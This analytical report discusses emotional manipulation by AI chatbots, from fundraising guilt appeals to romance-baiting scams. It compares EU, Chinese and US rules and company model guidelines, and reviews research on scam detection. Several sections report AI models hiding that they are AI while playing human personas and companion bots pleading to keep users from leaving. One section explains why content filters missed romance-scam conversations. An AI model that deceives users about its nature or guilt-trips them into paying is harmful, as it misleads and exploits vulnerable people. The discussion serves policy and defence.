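The text of the third appeal can be true and ordinary. Whether the appeal is manipulative depends on why the reader received it and how it affects them. A widow may have a very good reason to give to the hospice that cared for her husband. If a shelter secretly bought a list of recently bereaved people, Susser and colleagues would object to the secrecy. A letter that began "We are writing because we saw your husband's obituary" would be open about the targeting, but many people would find it worse.

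There is a similar gap when an AI says it is hurt. El-Sayed and colleagues assume that AI systems can't have emotions, so any display of them could deceive. But a reader may know that the pain isn't real and still feel guilty enough to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to the general view that manipulation is hidden influence, because people usually notice guilt trips and nagging but still commonly call them manipulation.

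Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. This doesn't fit companion chatbots that act needy, because they openly try to keep the user from leaving.

Noggle's original account has trouble with open pressure too, because a person who gives in to nagging may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 he proposed that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgment. A donor who decides £10 is too much, but pays it to make the chatbot stop pleading, would fit this description. Philosophers still dispute whether all manipulative pressure works this way.

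Another difficulty is that a shelter's chatbot may induce guilt without anyone there intending it. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classifies Noggle's account as one that focuses on the person doing the influencing. Michael Klenk's account, which the encyclopedia also describes, suits this case better. He argues that manipulators don't care whether their methods show people good reasons to act. A shelter that tells a chatbot only to raise as much money as possible, and never checks how it does so, could be manipulating donors in this sense.

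*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. This argument matters for the European ban, which requires more than a manipulative technique.

### The EU's threshold of significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans manipulation by AI only if it meets four conditions. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain them in detail. The table applies them to a shelter's chatbot that asks for £10 and to a romance-baiting scam run by an AI.

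| Condition | Shelter's chatbot | Romance scam |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses the AI system | Yes | Yes |
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Not with a true story, but possibly if it says it is hurt | Yes |
| The techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and so change what they decide | Doubtful | Yes |
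| The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely for £10 | Yes, if the victim could lose their savings |

So the shelter's chatbot would probably be legal under this article even if it pretended to be hurt. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites may not use AI to trick users into spending money, which makes the ban sound broader than it is. Tricking someone into spending £10 would rarely count as significant harm.

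A prosecutor might argue that pressuring a million people into giving £10 each significantly harms a group, since the article covers groups as well as individuals. But the guidelines call for reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

Akbulut and colleagues deliberately set no such threshold in their manipulation study, partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

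The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. According to the guidelines, it can cover manipulative techniques that a system learned in training. However, incidental manipulation doesn't count if the company behind the system took suitable precautions.

EU consumer law has a lower threshold. It covers misleading or aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy something, even if the loss is small. That could include an AI companion pleading with a user to renew a subscription. Whether the law would apply to a charity is less clear, because a donor isn't buying anything.

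A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. DLA Piper (2025) notes that these can include emotional weaknesses, but the ban applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Grief isn't on that list, but an AI that exploited an elderly widow's loneliness might break the rule if it was likely to cause significant harm.

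Organisations that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Criminal gangs outside Europe have little reason to fear these fines, but the bans put more useful pressure on AI companies. The guidelines expect these companies to guard against foreseeable misuse through safer design, technical safeguards and restrictions on use. The bans also apply to developers of open models, which matters because these models may be the cheapest for scammers to use.

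The bans became enforceable in August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about six months later, found that no authority had announced any enforcement.

### What the EU's disclosure rules require

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure of AI use but does not address emotional pressure. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, and some AI-generated content must be labelled. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) reports that the Commission published its guidance less than two weeks before the rules took effect. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Mondaq, 2026).

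A breach doesn't require harm, so a shelter whose chatbot hid that it was an AI could be breaking the law even if every donor was happy. But a chatbot could satisfy the duty to disclose by saying, "I'm an AI, and it breaks my heart when you refuse," even though the second half of that sentence might mislead donors.

Disclosing the use of AI does not always protect a company from the manipulation ban. The European Commission notes that deceptive techniques can still distort people's behaviour after a notice, and are illegal if they meet the ban's other conditions. The duty to disclose can also reduce donations to honest charities. In several experiments, donors gave less, or said they would, when they knew about the AI.

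### China's rules on emotional relationships with AI

China regulates these relationships more directly. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that five government agencies issued rules on human-like AI on 10 April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services that offer the public in China continuous emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and communication style.

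*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as China's first to treat inducement by human-like AI as the central risk. A draft from December 2025 would have banned "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions. It would also have forbidden companion apps to prevent users from leaving. Neither provision required significant harm, so the draft could have covered a companion that pleads for a small payment.

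The shelter's chatbot probably falls outside the Chinese rules if it makes one request and then ends the conversation. A fundraising avatar that sends donors birthday wishes for years comes much closer to continuous emotional interaction, but the rules could apply only if the charity offered it to people in China.

China's rules do little for victims of romance scams in other countries. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft did not cover products aimed at users overseas. The final rules are also limited to services for the public in China. A gang that targeted people in China would be committing fraud whether or not these rules applied.

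The final rules give some groups special protection. For instance, services may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour, according to *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026). In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering a person's mental state. Their proposal could help a grieving reader, whom a test based on age would miss. But a company would then have to find out who is grieving, which is information a manipulative fundraiser would want.

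### US fraud, charity and companion laws

US law has no general ban on emotional manipulation by AI, but the federal wire fraud statute makes it a crime to obtain money through lies sent electronically, usually punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The statute covers romance scams whether a person or an AI writes the messages.

A true sad story isn't fraud, however hard it is to resist. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed states to sue fundraisers who intentionally mislead donors about how donations will be used. So a state could act against a shelter that invented the 40 families or spent the £10 on something else. A state would find it harder to sue over a chatbot's false claim to be sad, because the claim would have to be important to the donor's decision.

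Many states also require charities to register before they ask the public for money. Registration can help expose a fake shelter, but it doesn't limit how much a registered shelter may use guilt to raise money.

The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a government agency or a business, and it treats nonprofits as businesses. A scammer who pretends to be an existing charity breaks the rule. A scammer who poses as an invented charity or romantic partner may not, though other laws against deception would still apply. In 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals.

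California's 2019 law on bots has a similar gap for charities. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but it doesn't cover requests for donations.

State laws on companion chatbots focus on safety. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, also has a rule on suicide, requires disclosure if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and gives minors extra protections. Neither law limits emotional appeals for money to adults.

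*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares these laws with China's draft and concludes that American law lets adults choose their own relationships with AI and steps in only for extreme dangers such as suicide. That is broadly right, although the duty to disclose the use of AI also applies when nobody is in danger.

The shelter's chatbot probably isn't a companion under either law if it talks to each donor only once. A gang that secretly used an AI companion would ignore the duty to disclose it, as it already ignores the law against fraud. These laws are more likely to affect a legitimate companion app, but both would allow a needy reply to a goodbye if the user knew the companion was an AI.

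### What developers tell their models

AI companies' own rules come closer to the philosophers' question. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, lets Claude appeal to people's emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant", a test that resembles Noggle's account. It also forbids Claude to exploit psychological weaknesses. It suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them, which resembles the account of Susser and colleagues.

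Under these rules, Claude could tell a donor about the 40 families but could not invent them. It could not use someone's recent loss to wear down their resistance. The constitution also bars businesses from having Claude use false urgency or exploit emotions against their own users' interests.

These standards apply most clearly to what Claude says on its own behalf. Under the constitution, a persuasive appeal that Claude drafts at a charity's request doesn't count as Claude's own sincere statement. Claude is still supposed to consider the harm the appeal could do, so it may help with a one-sided appeal but should refuse a fraudulent one.

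OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instructs models not to steer users through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. It also discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Under the Model Spec, models should not confidently claim to have subjective experience, or to lack it. A model that said "Your refusal hurts me" would break that rule whether or not an AI can feel pain.

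Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, as a dangerous ability to watch for rather than a style of writing to avoid. The concern is that someone could misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that guilt-trips donors into giving £10 would fall far below that threshold.

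Models don't always follow written rules. In the Chinese dating apps that Anthropic discovered in 2026, Claude played personas that were presented to users as human, although its constitution forbids this deception. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, by Gressel and colleagues, tested older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that had been instructed to keep up a human persona, and none disclosed that it was an AI when asked. If an operator can stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI, asking does little to protect a victim.

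### Why content filters missed romance-baiting

Companies can also run a filter, a separate program that checks messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, and 250 conversations of each of three other kinds. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the romance-baiting conversations for accuracy. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged even one message in it.

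| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper nevertheless gives the detection rate for romance-baiting as 0.0%, because the researchers read the flagged conversations and found that the filters had flagged only harmless messages. In one, the scammer wrote that they were "rooting for your awkwardness", and the filter flagged this as harassment.

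A flag on a real scam conversation can still be a false alarm if it came from a random error. OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the romance-baiting conversations and only one ordinary chat, but this may not make a flag a useful warning sign. The scam conversations were very long, which gave the tool many chances to make a mistake. One random error in every 1,350 turns would be enough to flag about 19% of 280-turn conversations. If the ordinary chats were much shorter, length alone could explain most of the difference.

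Llama Guard did well on tax scams because those messages contained threats and urgent demands. The romance-baiting conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, so they consisted mostly of compliments, invented life stories and concern for the victim. A filter that blocked such messages would also block messages between friends and real couples.

The test shows that a company can't rely on the filters to find this kind of scam in its early stages. OpenAI's tool and Perspective look mainly for abusive or otherwise harmful language rather than fraud, so their failure isn't surprising. The test doesn't show whether the filters would catch the later pitch for a fake investment.

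### Looking at whole conversations

Gressel and colleagues propose looking for patterns over time instead, such as a relationship that becomes close unusually fast before the conversation turns to money. Neither part is suspicious on its own, since people fall in love quickly and friends discuss investments.

Scams that build affection before asking for money are harder to detect because no single company can see everything. A model's developer may see weeks of affectionate messages but not the request for money, because a senior scammer has usually taken over by then. The victim's bank sees the payment but not the messages that led to it. A messaging app may carry the whole conversation, but scammers often move victims to encrypted apps whose owners can't read it.

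Even a good scam detector would raise many false alarms, because most conversations aren't scams. If one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, a detector that catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations would raise about 11 false alarms for every scam it catches.

| Out of a million conversations | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 1,000 | 900 |
| Others | 999,000 | 9,990 |

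Only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be scams. That may be good enough for a private warning, which would briefly irritate an innocent couple, but not for blocking accounts automatically, because the company would cut off 11 innocent conversations for every scam.

A detector could also look for manipulation directly. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest having a language model classify manipulative text, or training a classifier to do it. The AI judge in the later Google DeepMind study was unreliable on harder cases, and it looked for tactics such as guilt and fear, which a patient scammer may not use for weeks.

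Gressel and colleagues also suggest that people test a suspicious partner with tasks that AI does badly, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tests can go out of date whenever a better model appears. They also wouldn't expose the scam workers who use ChatGPT to polish their messages, because those workers could solve the puzzles themselves.

### Payment delays and warnings to victims

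A bank can intervene without knowing who wrote the messages. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to restrict a likely victim's bank accounts for 30 days at a time, even if the victim insists that the payment is genuine.

Delaying a payment should help most when the scam depends on sudden fear, as in a call from a fake police officer. After a day or two, the victim may have calmed down and spoken to someone they trust. A delay should help less in romance-baiting, because the victim already trusts the scammer, who can keep texting in the meantime. The scammer might describe the bank's questions as proof that banks don't want ordinary people to get rich.

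UK banks also have a financial reason to stop these payments. Since October 2024, they have generally had to refund people tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. But the rule doesn't cover transfers to an account the victim controls. Victims of fake investments often send money to their own cryptocurrency account first and pass it on from there, so they may get nothing back.

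Warnings can work, at least against simpler scams. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Scheibe and colleagues warned past fraud victims about one of two telephone scams. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called them all and tried the same one of those scams. Both warnings made people less likely to accept. The warning about the scam being tried led to more outright refusals, but it became less effective over time, while the other warning did not.

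That trial involved a single call from a stranger. Romance-baiting can last for months, so a specific warning at the start might wear off before the scammer mentions money. A warning at the moment of payment would be fresher, but by then the victim may trust the scammer more than the bank.

Banks could test this by randomly assigning suspicious payments to a delay alone, a delay with a written warning or a delay with a phone call. They would need to follow customers for several months rather than just count cancelled payments, because someone who cancels a transfer may send the money through another bank the next day.
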